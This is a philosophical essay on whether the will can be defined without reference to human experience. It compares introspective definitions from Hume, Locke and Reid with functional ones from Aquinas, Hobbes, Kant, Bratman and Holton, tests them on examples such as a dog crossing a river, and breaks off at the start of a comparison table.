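# Defining the Will Beyond the Human Case, and What Introspection Can Show About It

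## What is meant by the will, and what would define it without human experience?

The will is the capacity to settle on a course of action and carry it out. A single exercise of it, such as deciding to stand up, is called an act of willing, or volition. In everyday speech, people have strong or weak wills, and philosophers have long discussed the will in connection with praise, temptation and freedom. Nearly all of this concerns human beings, who seem to know their own willing from the inside. Whether a crow or a computer program has a will is harder to say, partly because it is unclear what the question means. If the will is something that people know only by feeling it, nobody can check whether a crow has one. Checking would require a definition that does not depend on that feeling.

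Many recent philosophers avoided the word "will" because they thought the will mysterious and superfluous, according to May (2009) in *Review of Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. The book under review, by the philosopher Richard Holton, brings the word back. Even Holton does not expect one account to capture everything people say about the will, as May's review in *Metapsychology* notes.

### Wanting, deciding, starting and keeping at it

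William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), describes a person in bed on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. She knows she will be late, tells herself she must get up, and goes on lying there, possibly for an hour. The everyday word "will" does not distinguish between wanting to be up, deciding to get up, starting to move, and staying up once she feels the cold.

A woman lying in bed can want both to get up and to stay warm, and she can go on wanting both all morning without settling which to do. A decision settles it. Ginet, in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that Holton defines a choice as the act of forming an intention that ends deliberation. The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as "conduct-controlling" and desires as only "potential influencers" of action (quoted in Alonso 2017). If she merely wanted, last night, to get up at seven,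 she might not even try when seven came, and that would not make her desire defective. In Bratman's (1987) planning theory, intentions are elements of partial plans and feed into further reasoning, so once she has decided to get up at seven, she can set an alarm and arrange to meet someone at eight.

Starting to move is a further event, and it does not always follow a noticed decision. James thought that people more often than not get up "without any struggle or decision at all". The sleeper starts thinking about the day and forgets both the warmth and the cold. It occurs to her that she must lie there no longer, nothing in her mind opposes the thought, and she finds that she is up. On James's account, the idea of a movement produces the movement unless a rival idea blocks it, and an express act of consent is needed only when there is a rival to overcome. He was generalising from his own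 mornings, though many readers will probably recognise the experience. The case is a problem for defining the will by a felt moment of decision, because the sleeper gets up without one, yet her getting up is hardly involuntary in the way a sneeze is.

A decision can also occur without movement, as when a paralysed patient decides to raise an arm and it doesn't move. James held that the willing is still complete, because it ends when the idea of the act prevails in the mind, and what the muscles then do is a matter for physiology. The everyday sense of "will" is broader and includes carrying out the act.

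Persistence is also part of what people mean by the will. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention part of whose function is to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. Weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those inclinations. He asks how anyone manages to stick to a resolution. Suppose a smoker prefers giving up soon to never giving up, but also prefers, each time, smoking this cigarette to resisting it. She can always smoke this one and still give up soon, so if she simply acts on her strongest desire, she never stops. A defender of the strongest-desire view can reply that she also wants to be resolute, or that she believes giving up depends on resisting this cigarette. Holton answers that sticking to a resolution feels like effort, not like one desire beating another, and that people who regulate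 themselves against their inclinations show raised blood pressure and pulse. He concludes that will-power is a distinct faculty. The measurements are better evidence of effort than of a distinct faculty, and Ginet doubts that it is yet clear what evidence would show will-power to be distinct from the power people use in other mental work.

Studies have measured how often people fail to do what they intend. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, describes a review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. A median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of 7% of those who intended not to act did so anyway. Sheeran and Webb report in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53 across a wider set of 422 studies, which leaves about 70% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Some of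 these "intentions" may have been little more than wishes on a questionnaire, so the figures could overstate how often real decisions fail. Still, the difference between 47% and 7% suggests that, for behaviour of this kind, an intention is close to necessary but far from sufficient.

### Free will, consciousness, goals and intelligence

Free will is a will that meets some further condition, usually that the agent could have chosen otherwise or controls the choice. Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if earlier causes determine every choice. Ginet complains that Holton dismisses this view without argument, but both agree that people make choices. If the incompatibilists are right and everything has determining causes, the woman in bed lacks free will but still decides to get up. So an animal or a machine could have a will even if everything it did had a complete causal explanation,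 though that will might not be free.

Being conscious, in the sense of having experiences, is not enough for making a decision. The riser in James's example is conscious throughout the hour in which she fails to get up. It is less clear whether there can be willing with no experience at all. James's example does not establish that there can, because the riser is awake and thinking even when she loses track of the warmth and the cold. At most, it shows that a person can act voluntarily without an experience of deciding.

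Goal-directed action is action that depends on what the agent represents as its outcome and on how much the agent currently values that outcome. An animal might head for food in this way without ever having weighed food against something else or had to hold to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes involuntary behaviour, purposeful activity (such as a spider's, in Harry Frankfurt's example) and intentional action. A later edition of the entry adds that the agent can be immediately aware of what he is doing and for what purpose. Goal-directedness falls short of will if that awareness is part of what "will" means, but the spider's case is more open if awareness is only something that usually accompanies willing in people.

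Intelligence, the ability to work out what is true or what would be best, is distinct from the will, because a person can exercise either without the other. Holton imagines a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but has never intended to give it up. Nothing is wrong with his reasoning, but he has not decided to act on it. Holton also points out, in Ginet's summary, that people often choose an option without judging it to be best, most often because they lack the time or resources to find out. Always picking the best answer therefore shows that a system has good judgement, but leaves open whether it settles on anything and acts on it.

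### Introspection and functional definition

People know about their own decisions partly through introspection, which means learning about one's own present mental states in a way not open to outside observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions: the process must be about mental states, only one's own, and only those that are current or just past. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, since anyone else in the room could learn it the same way. The entry also distinguishes between introspecting attitudes, which include intentions, and introspecting conscious experiences. The same process may not reach both. The woman in bed may know from the inside that she intends to get up without knowing it through any particular feeling.

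A functional definition identifies a state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. In a simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A certain kind of nerve activity may play that part in human beings, but if something else played it in a Martian or an android, the definition would count that as pain too.

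One might object that these definitions use other mental words, here "belief" and "desire", which people also know from their own case. The philosopher David Lewis, building on Frank Ramsey's work, had a method for removing such words. He would write down all the theory's claims about the mental states, replace each mental term with a variable, and assert that there are states that fit the resulting description. Here is a toy version for the will.

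> There are states x and y such that situations that allow several movements tend to cause x; x delays those movements and tends to cause y; and y ends x, tends to cause one of the movements, and tends to keep causing it when new stimuli would otherwise have caused a different one.

Here x plays the role of deliberation and y the role of an intention. On this toy definition, which doesn't use the words "decide" or "feel", a thing has a will if it has two states related as x and y are.

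### Three meanings of "without reference to human experience"

To ask for a definition of the will without reference to human experience is to ask for one of three things:

- The definition does not mention experience.
- Someone who had never willed anything could understand it.
- Investigators can apply it to a system whose experience is unknown.

A definition of the will that does not mention experience is different from one that can be understood without experience. Consider "the power to make up one's mind". No word in it stands for a feeling, so it does not mention experience. But James would presumably have thought that a being that had never made up its mind could not understand it. He opens his chapter on the will by remarking that desire, wish and will are states that everyone knows and that "no definition can make plainer". Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes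 that the quality of seeing red would be difficult or impossible to convey to a blind person. But a blind person can learn a great deal about red, such as which things are red and what red lights are for. A being without a will might likewise learn everything that decisions do. Whether it would then understand the word "will" depends on whether the experience it lacks is part of the word's meaning, which is the point in dispute.

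The definition "a felt event that causes a bodily movement" explicitly mentions experience. A creature with sensations but no will could still understand it, since it knows what feeling is and could learn what a cause is. But investigators could not apply it to a system whose experience is unknown.

A third candidate is "whatever state usually accompanies the feeling of deciding in people". This definition uses the feeling only to identify the state. Once researchers had found the state, they could look for it in an octopus without first finding out whether the octopus feels anything. But they would have to decide what counts as the same state. If it must be the same type of neural activity, the definition excludes anything without a humanlike brain from the start, which critics of such definitions call chauvinism. If the state only has to play the same role, the definition becomes a functional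 one.

The toy functional definition meets the first demand. It plausibly meets the second, since someone could understand "delays" and "causes" without ever having willed anything. It meets the third wherever investigators can trace causes inside the system.

### Definitions and tests

A definition fixes what it takes to have a will. A test supplies evidence that something has one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) illustrates functional definition with the mousetrap: one might count anything that traps or kills mice as a mousetrap. Dead mice on the kitchen floor are evidence of a trap, but a trap fresh from the shop has caught nothing and is a trap already, and the mice may be the work of a cat. (A cat also kills mice, so the definition as worded lets the cat in. Functional definitions often need tightening.)

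Getting out of bed is evidence of a decision to get up in much the same way, but it can mislead. The paralysed patient decides to get up and does not move, while someone whose companion tips them onto the floor is out of bed without having decided anything. Logical behaviourists held that statements about mental states mean the same as statements about dispositions to behave. Their view left no room for this kind of error, which counted against it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, critics pointed to people who suppress every sign of severe pain and to skilled actors who produce the signs without the pain.

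People's reports about themselves are also evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a method that treats such reports as data without taking them at face value. James quotes a physician's account of a boy with almost no bodily sensation who thought he was opening and shutting his hand while someone held it still. The boy was wrong about his hand, but he may well have been right that he was trying to move it. Anyone who wants to say he was right about trying needs a view of what willing is that does not come from the test alone.

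### The difficulty

A definition based on the human case starts from the only case anybody knows from the inside, and may never apply beyond it. Suppose someone defines the will by the feeling of effort that Holton stresses. James thought that the immense majority of human decisions involve no effort, and that people overestimate the effort involved because they remember how hard the decision looked beforehand. If he was right, the definition excludes most human willing. Widening it to "whatever deciding feels like" would include some of those decisions, but not the mornings when there was no felt decision, and it would not help us tell whether the crow's choices feel like anything.

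A definition of the will that leaves out the feeling of willing can apply beyond humans, but it may no longer describe the will. David Hume included the feeling, defining the will as an impression of which people are conscious. Thomas Hobbes left it out and defined the will as the last appetite in deliberation. The toy definition also leaves it out, and a lift controller might satisfy it. When two calls come in, the controller holds the lift for a moment, picks a floor, and keeps the lift moving there even though a new call arrives from somewhere nearer. Some people will accept that the lift has a very simple will. Others will want to add conditions that exclude the lift, but it is hard to see how they could choose those conditions without relying on what they find in themselves.

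## Is the will something that can only be known by feeling it?

Some philosophers thought that people can learn what the word "will" means only from what they find in themselves. David Hume held one of the strongest forms of this view in *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). By the will he meant "nothing but the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. He thought it impossible to define this impression and needless to describe it further. Readers can find the impression he meant by lifting an arm and noticing what it feels like.

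### Why Hume thought nobody could define it

Hume uses "impression" as a technical term. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, he divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are sensations, passions and emotions as people first have them, and ideas, the fainter copies people use in thinking. Both can be simple or complex. The perception of an apple is complex because a person can tell its colour, taste and smell apart, while the perception of its particular red is simple because it has no parts.

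Hume's main principle is that every simple idea first comes from a simple impression that it resembles. People can imagine a city with golden pavements and ruby walls without having seen one, because they can build it from simpler ideas, but they have to eat pineapple to have an idea of its taste. As evidence, he points out that impressions come before ideas, since adults teach a child what scarlet is by showing the child something scarlet, and that people born blind have no ideas of colour. He admits one exception, which is that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from the neighbouring ones.

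Hume's account of definition explains why he refuses to define the will. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his later *Enquiry* (1748), he says that a definition lists the simple ideas that make up a complex one. When a simple idea is unclear, we can only produce the impression it came from. If willing is a simple impression, it cannot be defined, for the same reason that the taste of pineapple cannot.

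It is less clear that willing is simple. Hume likens it to pride and humility, which he also thought simple, but doesn't argue the point further. His exception, the missing shade of blue, may matter here too, although he thought it too unusual to be important. Perhaps a creature that knew desire, effort and expectation could work out what willing is like, as someone who has seen the other shades of blue could work out the missing one.

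Millican (2019), in *Hume on the Will, and on Free Will*, objects that the will cannot be an impression. Hume elsewhere describes the will as a faculty that acts, exerts itself and responds to motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could have an impression of a faculty. Millican suggests that Hume was thinking of volition, a single act of will. On that reading, the definition still works, and a thing has a will if it can have impressions of this kind.

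In *The Will as Impression*, Connolly argues that Hume's impression has no content, which is a harder problem to repair. In the older theory of Thomas Aquinas, by contrast, willing is always willing something, and people know what they are doing without having to observe it. If James's riser decides to get up, the impression alone does not make this a decision to get up rather than to stay in bed all day. Hume could answer that an idea of getting up comes with the impression, but the idea of staying in bed is also in her mind. To say which idea belongs to the willing, he would probably have to say which one the willing tends to bring about, and so appeal to something beyond the feeling.

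### Looking inward without defining the will as a feeling

John Locke also relied on introspection in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), where he asks how people get the idea of a power to begin something. He thought that watching bodies gives them only an obscure idea of it, because a billiard ball that hits another only passes on motion that it got from the cue. In his view, people get the idea of beginning a motion from "reflection", the mind's observation of its own operations, when they find that a mere thought can move parts of their bodies that were at rest. Locke also warned that words like "choosing" and "preferring" would not convey what volition is unless readers reflected on what they do when they will. For example, a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say that he wills to fly.

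Yet Locke did go on to define volition as an act in which the mind knowingly exerts the control it takes itself to have over some part of the person, and the will as the power to do this. By this definition, any agent that can think about its own actions, and prefer doing them to not doing them, has a will. The definition doesn't mention how willing feels, and readers need the feeling only to understand the definition.

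Thomas Reid, in *The Will*, the second of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), approved of Locke's definition of volition and shortened it to the mind's determination to do, or not to do, something it thinks is in its power. Reid conceded that "determination" is only another word for volition, but he didn't consider this a fault because he thought the simplest acts of the mind have no logical definition. A logical definition sets out the parts of a concept, as his modern editor Jonathan Bennett illustrates with the definition of a circle. In another essay, published in modernised English by Early Modern Texts, Reid compares these simple acts to scarlet, which a person has to see to get a clear notion of it.

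Reid calls volition indefinable, but he still describes it in some detail. He holds that a person who wills must will something, and that it must be an action of her own that she believes is in her power. So a father can desire that his children be happy, but he cannot will it.

These remarks allow Reid to sort cases without asking what anyone feels. He denies that a newborn baby wills to suck, because it has no conception of sucking. He gives a hungry dog that leaves meat alone for fear of a beating as an example of determination without judgement. So someone can hold that only a person who has willed can understand the word "will", and still apply the word on grounds other than feeling.

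### A dog and a machine

Hume's definition does not allow this. If willing is just the impression, a dog that stops at the kerb wills to stop only if it has that impression. Its hesitation, training and brain activity are at best signs of it. If two dogs matched in all these respects, but one had the impression and the other felt nothing, only the first would will to stop, though no vet could find any difference between them. Two copies of the same machine could differ in the same way.

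In *Of the direct passions*, Hume declines to discuss the will in animals because he thinks it evidently has the same nature and causes as in human beings. *Of the reason of animals* gives the kind of reasoning he relied on. Animals act outwardly much as people do, so people judge that they are inwardly similar. In his example, a dog infers its master's anger from his tone of voice, and if beatings start to follow a different signal, the dog changes its expectations. But this is behavioural evidence for something that Hume did not define by behaviour. Such evidence is weaker still for a machine built to imitate people, since the imitation would explain the resemblance whether or not the machine had any impressions.

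The fact that nobody can check for the impression does not make the definition false, since there may be truths that nobody can discover.

Hume's definition also has trouble with cases like James's riser, who got up without noticing any decision. Hume remarks that people easily miss the operations of their own minds when they try to examine them, so he could say that she had the impression and missed it. But he defined the will as an impression that people are conscious of. Perhaps she was conscious of it for a moment and then forgot, and it is hard to see what could rule that out.

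### What the feeling leaves out

Locke thought that people find in themselves a power to move their bodies. Hume denied this, arguing in the *Enquiry* that people learn that their limbs obey them only from experience, in the same way that they learn that flames are hot. The will moves the tongue and the fingers but not the heart or the liver. If people felt the power itself, they would understand why it moves some organs and not others, but they don't. Anatomy also supports Hume, because when someone raises an arm, the first things to move are muscles, nerves and perhaps something smaller still, and the person is unaware of them. Even control over one's own thoughts varies with health and the time of day, and people discover this by trying.

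Hume's best-known argument concerns a man whose arm has just become paralysed. When the man tries to move it, he is as conscious of a power to do so as any healthy person, though he has no such power. Hume holds that consciousness never deceives, so he concludes that neither the paralysed man nor the healthy one is ever conscious of a power.

This seems weaker than the argument from anatomy, because an opponent can say that the paralysed man is mistaken. People sometimes see water that isn't there, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever sees water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, Reid held that people are conscious of exerting power when they choose, and that anyone who pays attention will notice the effort. He may be right about the effort, but feeling an effort is different from feeling that the arm will go up.

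If Hume is right about power, the impression can reveal at most the settling part of the will, and people learn about the carrying-out part by seeing what happens. Wood (2014), in *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency*, notes that critics have called Hume's picture "philosophically confused" and "defective", but argues that it is neither evidently implausible nor a sign of a flaw in his empiricism. In that picture, volition and action are separable, so either could occur without the other.

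If only experience connects the impression of willing with movement, the same impression might have regularly come before sneezes. A creature that felt it before every sneeze would then be willing each time, if the impression alone defines the will. Hume could exclude this creature by insisting on his clause about knowingly giving rise to a movement, but then the feeling alone would no longer define the will.

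### Ryle's two objections

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea of acts of willing under the heading "The Myth of Volitions". The blog post *Ryle on the will* (2016) explains that his target was the doctrine that the mind directs the body by means of special mental acts. Ryle thought that if such acts preceded everything people do voluntarily, people would perform a great many of them every morning and should be able to say roughly how many, or whether the one before breakfast was harder than the one after it. But nobody can answer these questions, and people outside philosophy don't try to. Ryle concluded that theorists had invented volitions.

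Hume's view that the will is a simple impression would explain why people have trouble describing their volitions, but not why, as Ryle noticed, they don't report having them. People can't describe the taste of pineapple either, yet they can usually say whether they had any today. Reid has a better explanation. He held that small efforts are the same in kind as great ones, and that people have no name for them because nothing about them demands attention. But his evidence for most volitions is then an extrapolation from the strenuous ones, when the point of looking inward was to observe volitions directly.

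People do report making decisions, and can often say when they made them. Ryle accepted this, but replied that most voluntary actions do not follow indecision, so decisions cannot be the acts that the doctrine requires. His reply seems right, and it counts heavily against the claim that a felt act comes before every voluntary action. It leaves open whether the decisions people do notice are essentially felt.

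Ryle's other objection is a regress:

1. An action is voluntary only if an act of willing causes it.
2. Acts of willing are themselves either voluntary or involuntary.
3. If an act of willing is voluntary, an earlier act of willing must have caused it, and another must have caused that one, without end.
4. If it is involuntary, it is hard to see why the action it causes should count as voluntary.

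The usual reply limits the first step to bodily movements and ordinary thinking. A payment can be due because someone promised it, and the promise needs no earlier promise behind it. In the same way, an act of willing might make a movement voluntary without itself being voluntary in that sense. Locke, who believed in volitions, had used a similar regress two and a half centuries earlier. He thought it absurd to ask whether a man is at liberty to will whichever he pleases, because the question supposes that one will determines the acts of another, and so on to infinity.

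If the first step is limited in this way, the regress does not start. Ryle's opponents still need to explain what makes an act of willing something the agent does rather than something that merely happens to her. In any case, the regress is as much a problem for unfelt acts of willing as for felt ones, so it is not really an objection to defining the will by a feeling.

### Wittgenstein's private sample

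Ludwig Wittgenstein's objection in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) does concern the feeling. He imagines someone who keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" in other words, so he concentrates on the sensation and decides to call it "S". Hume's reader does much the same with "will" when she lifts her arm and notices what she feels.

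Suppose that she has a feeling the next morning and says, "There it is again." For the word to mean anything, using it correctly must differ from merely seeming to. Her only standard is yesterday's impression, which she cannot bring back to compare with today's. Today's impression seems the same to her, but nothing would count as her being wrong about that. Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case no use is correct or incorrect, so the private ceremony gave the word no meaning.

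A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check ultimately depends on somebody recognising something. Someone who checks a train time against a timetable still has to recognise the figures on the page. Defenders of Wittgenstein answer that another passenger can read the timetable too, but nobody else can observe Hume's impression. How convincing this answer is depends on whether a standard must be open to others or one's own fallible memory can be enough, and philosophers still disagree about that.

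Hume's reader can also point out that her impression is less isolated than the diarist's, because it occurs when she knowingly moves her body, and other people can see her do that. They can correct her if she says "I willed it" about a knee jerk. Wittgenstein could accept a word that people learn and correct in this way, but its meaning would no longer come from the private sample alone. If the word's meaning depends partly on what people do, then what a dog does may be directly relevant to whether it wills, and not merely a clue to a hidden feeling.

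### Is willing like heat or like pain?

People could use the feeling of willing to pick out what the word "will" refers to, without making the feeling part of the word's meaning. Saul Kripke explained this idea, called fixing the reference of a word, in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970. People pick out heat by the sensation of warmth, but scientists found that heat is the motion of molecules, and molecules were moving long before anything could feel warm. Fires would still have been hot if people had evolved with nerves that did not respond to them.

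Kripke argued that pain, unlike heat, is not distinct from the sensation by which people pick it out. Anything that feels like pain is pain, and if nobody feels anything, there is no pain, whatever is going on in the nerves.

On this middle position, people learn what "will" stands for by noticing what it is like to decide or to try, and the word then refers to whatever state in them that feeling indicates. Locke and Reid would be right that people need to look inward to understand the word, but a dog could still will without feeling anything, as a fire can be hot with nobody near it. This works only if willing is like heat. If it is like pain, a state without the feeling is not willing, and we can no more check whether a dog has a will than we can under Hume's definition.

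The case of the paralysed man gives some support to the comparison with pain. Like the boy whose hand someone held still, he is wrong about moving but seems to be right about trying. If it seems to him that he is trying, then surely he is. Trying would then be like pain, with no gap between appearance and reality. Many people also feel that a lift controller does not will anything, and a natural explanation is that it has no experience. Another is that it has no conception of what it is doing, which Reid would have thought enough to rule out a will.

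The case for comparing the will to heat, which can exist without being felt, is stronger when an intention lasts. A woman who decides at midnight to get up at seven still intends to get up while she is in dreamless sleep and feels nothing. No pain lasts through the night unfelt. Someone who thinks the will is like pain can reply that only the decision at midnight was an act of willing, and that she felt it. But then the intention that gets her out of bed in the morning is not part of the will, or is only an after-effect of it.

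People can also be wrong about having decided. Locke describes a drunkard who sees his health and money going and secretly promises himself, as he gives in again, that this is the last time. He may have made a real resolution and broken it, or he may only have wished to stop and mistaken the wish for a resolution. He may not be able to tell which from his feelings at the time. By contrast, nobody would say that someone with a toothache had mistaken something else for pain. Experiments on the feeling of willing also bear on how often the feeling occurs without the act, or the act without the feeling.

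On balance, deciding looks more like heat, which can exist without being felt, while effort, and perhaps trying, look more like pain, which can't. Someone who insists that no one can decide without feeling it can say that deciding is like pain too, but then has to explain away the drunkard's second description and exclude the sleeper's intention from the will.

Taking willing to be like heat does not settle how widely the word applies. Arthur Schopenhauer, who also began with his own case, extended "will" to the force that makes a stone fall. The feeling also may not pick out a single state. People once gave the name "jade" to two different minerals because they look alike. The feeling of willing may likewise sometimes accompany deciding on an action and sometimes accompany straining to carry it out. If so, researchers could not learn from the feeling which of these to look for in a dog,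 and would have to choose between them by examining what each one does.

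## Can the will be defined by the part it plays in action?

Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant each defined the will by what it does, without mentioning how willing feels. A fourth definition of this kind comes from combining Michael Bratman's account of intention with Richard Holton's account of resolution. The four definitions differ on whether animals have a will, so it helps to apply them all to the same animal.

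Suppose a dog smells meat on the far side of a river. It runs to the edge, but the fast water frightens it and it backs away. It comes forward again, backs away again, and finally jumps in and swims across without anyone pushing or calling it.

### Aquinas: an appetite that follows reason

Aquinas thought that everything has inclinations towards what is good for it, and called these inclinations appetites. In *The will of the angels*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae* (begun around 1265), he sorts them by the knowledge they require. Stones and plants have a natural appetite, which requires no knowledge. Animals have a sensitive appetite for particular things they perceive, such as something sweet. A being with an intellect can also recognise things *as good*, so it can be inclined towards good in general. Aquinas calls this inclination the will, or rational appetite.

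This definition doesn't restrict the will to human beings. In *Whether there is will in God?*, another part of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that every being with an intellect has a will, so God has one. He considers the objection that an appetite is for something one lacks, while God lacks nothing, and answers that willing includes loving and enjoying a good one already has. He also holds that angels have wills, and that they choose without deliberating because they see immediately what people have to work out.

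For Aquinas, an act is voluntary if it starts within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of its end. A person knows that food is her end and that swimming is a means to it, so she can think about both and then go or stay. An animal perceives the food but does not know it as an end, and Aquinas says in *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* that it "is moved to the end at once". He concludes that animals act voluntarily only in an imperfect way and have no will.

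The dog at the river was not moved at once, which seems to count against Aquinas's view. He could reply by extending his account of a sheep that runs from a wolf. The sheep judges that the wolf is harmful, but nature implanted that judgment, and the sheep cannot judge otherwise. The dog might have two implanted judgments, one about meat and one about fast water, and move back and forth as one or the other gets stronger. It would then hesitate without comparing the two.

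Aquinas himself discusses a harder case in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?*. A hound following a stag reaches a point where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies to the target as if it could steer, and that clocks move in an orderly way, although the reasoning was the archer's or the clockmaker's. He thinks the hound's cleverness is likewise the work of God, who made it. As evidence that animals do not choose, he says that all animals of one kind always act in the same way.

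This is hard to believe about dogs. One dog will swim across while another from the same litter stays on the bank, and the dog that swims today may refuse tomorrow. Aquinas could say that the dogs differ in hunger or past experience, and that any dog in exactly the same condition would do the same. But then he needs a reason to think that people in exactly the same condition could choose differently, and we cannot get one by watching people. His reason is the theoretical one that no particular thing is the whole of what is good, so an agent that wants good in general is not bound to want this meat or that safe bank.

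*Approaching Other Animals with Caution* develops an account from Aquinas that is more generous to animals, arguing that they exercise nonrational counterparts of intention, deliberation and choice, directed at particular goods in their environments. On this view, the dog's hesitation can be a kind of deliberation. The dog would still have no will by Aquinas's definition, which requires reason.

### Hobbes: the last appetite before the action

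Hobbes took reason out of the definition. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he says that an appetite is a small motion inside the body towards the thing that causes it, and an aversion is a motion away from it. Deliberation is a series of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same action, which lasts until the agent has acted or thinks the action impossible. The will is the last appetite or aversion in the series, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting.

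Since animals go through the same series, Hobbes concludes that they deliberate, and that animals that deliberate "must necessarily also have" will. Elsewhere he mentions a horse that backs away from a strange shape and then comes forward again to avoid the spur, and he asks what else a person does in deliberating. The dog at the river is almost the same case. It willed to cross when its appetite for the meat took it into the water. If fear had sent it home, it would have willed to go home, and going home would have been just as voluntary.

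For Hobbes, the will is the act of willing, not a separate faculty that performs it. Earlier appetites that the dog did not act on are only inclinations. Hobbes argues that if every passing appetite for crossing made the crossing voluntary, every passing aversion would make it involuntary, so the same swim would be both.

He also has an argument against defining the will as rational appetite. Spelled out, it runs:

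1. A voluntary act is one that comes from the will.
2. If the will is rational appetite, then every voluntary act comes from a rational appetite.
3. An act that comes from a rational appetite cannot go against reason.
4. So, if the will is rational appetite, no voluntary act goes against reason.

But people often act against reason voluntarily, as when a smoker who has strong reasons to quit lights another cigarette. Hobbes concludes that the definition is wrong.

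Aquinas could deny the third step. He calls an appetite rational because it follows something the intellect has recognised as good, and the intellect can recognise something as good in one respect even when it is bad overall. The smoker correctly sees that the cigarette would be pleasant. So Hobbes's argument refutes only people who think "rational appetite" means a reasonable one. Her case is easier for Hobbes to explain, though. If she smokes despite judging that it would be better overall not to, Aquinas has to explain why her will followed the lesser good, whereas on Hobbes's definition she willed to smoke because that appetite came last.

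A more serious problem for Hobbes is that people make decisions in advance. On his account, a woman who decides at midnight to get up at seven is still deliberating, and has only an inclination, until she gets up or finds that she can't. Hobbes accepts this, and thinks people are speaking loosely when they say a man once had a will to do something that he then didn't do. But the woman at midnight seems to be in a different state from someone who is still wondering whether to get up, and Hobbes has no word for the difference.

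### Kant: acting on a principle

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), brought reason back into the definition of the will. He says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. He calls this capacity a will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of it, but someone who wants to divide a line into two equal parts draws arcs from its two ends because she knows a rule for doing it.

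The principles need not be moral. Kant points out that a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing someone are equally good as means to their ends. The poisoner who follows his rules exercises a will as much as the doctor does.

Kant says that the will is "nothing other than practical reason", but he has a reply to Hobbes's objection. He allows that a human will does not always agree with reason, because people also have inclinations. He thinks this is why moral principles take the form of commands for human beings, while "ought" would have no use for God, whose will would agree with reason anyway. A person who acts against reason still acts on a principle, though not a rational one. This reply works only if practical reason is a capacity that people can use badly, just as they can use their ability to do arithmetic and get a sum wrong.

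The dog has no will by this definition. It probably expects to get the meat if it swims, but an expectation about this meat and this river is not a principle. To act on a principle, it would need to have a general rule in mind, such as "take the way across that leads to food", and swim because the rule applied. The hound at the crossroads may not have a will either, even though its behaviour fits a rule of logic, because a clock's movements also fit rules. Kant's definition requires the hound to work out what to do from the rule, and its behaviour at one crossroads could not show that it did.

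Kant words the definition slightly differently in the third chapter. In Jonathan Bennett's translation, *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (2005), the will is "a kind of causality that living beings exert if they are rational". Taken literally, this means that something rational but not alive could not have a will. Kant gives no argument for the restriction there, and his definition in the second chapter does not include it. It is also unclear how much he meant by it, since he elsewhere explains life as a being's power to act according to the laws of its faculty of desire, which is not a biological description. Anyone who uses the phrase to deny that something has a will would have to explain why being alive matters for acting on principles.

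Kant treats freedom as a further property of the will. The will is free if it can be effective without outside causes determining it. He also argues that a rational being with a will must think of itself as free when it acts, but he treats this as a consequence of having a will and does not use it to define the will.

### Bratman and Holton: settling the question and holding to the answer

On Bratman's account, the woman who decides at midnight already has an intention, which tends to persist unless something gives her a reason to reconsider. Bratman thought people need states like this because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate their actions with what they and others will do later.

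Holton's resolutions are intentions that also serve to overcome inclinations the person expects to have. We can combine the two accounts and define a will as the ability to settle on an action and stick to it despite later temptation. Of the four definitions, this is the closest to the everyday sense of "will".

Whether the dog has a will in this sense depends on something that the story leaves out. Perhaps hunger and fear compete the whole way across, and hunger happens to stay slightly stronger at every stroke. Then Hobbes would say that the dog willed to cross, but it never settled anything. Or perhaps the contest ends while it is still on the bank. It stops reacting to the noise of the water and looks for a low place to get in, and when the cold frightens it more than anything did on the bank, it keeps swimming. In this version it has something like an intention, because it is no longer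 doing whatever its strongest inclination favours at the moment. (Its behaviour after the middle of the river is little help in telling the two versions apart. The far bank is then the nearer one, so fear would also make it swim on.)

The dog doesn't have a resolution in either version. It would have to expect, while still on the bank, that it would be afraid in the water, and form its intention partly to deal with that fear. Some animals may be able to do this, but nothing in the story suggests that the dog does. So the combined definition has a weaker form, which requires only settling on an action and keeping to it, and a stronger form, which also requires the power to resist temptation that one has foreseen. The dog may well have a will in the weaker sense, but probably not in the stronger. Harry Frankfurt's account instead requires the dog to want a particular one of its desires to be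 the one that moves it to act.

### Which features make the difference

The dog's case differs from others in several ways at once, so it helps to vary the details. The table gives a literal reading of each definition. Hobbes's definition comes from *Leviathan*.

| Case | Aquinas | Hobbes | Kant | Bratman and Holton |
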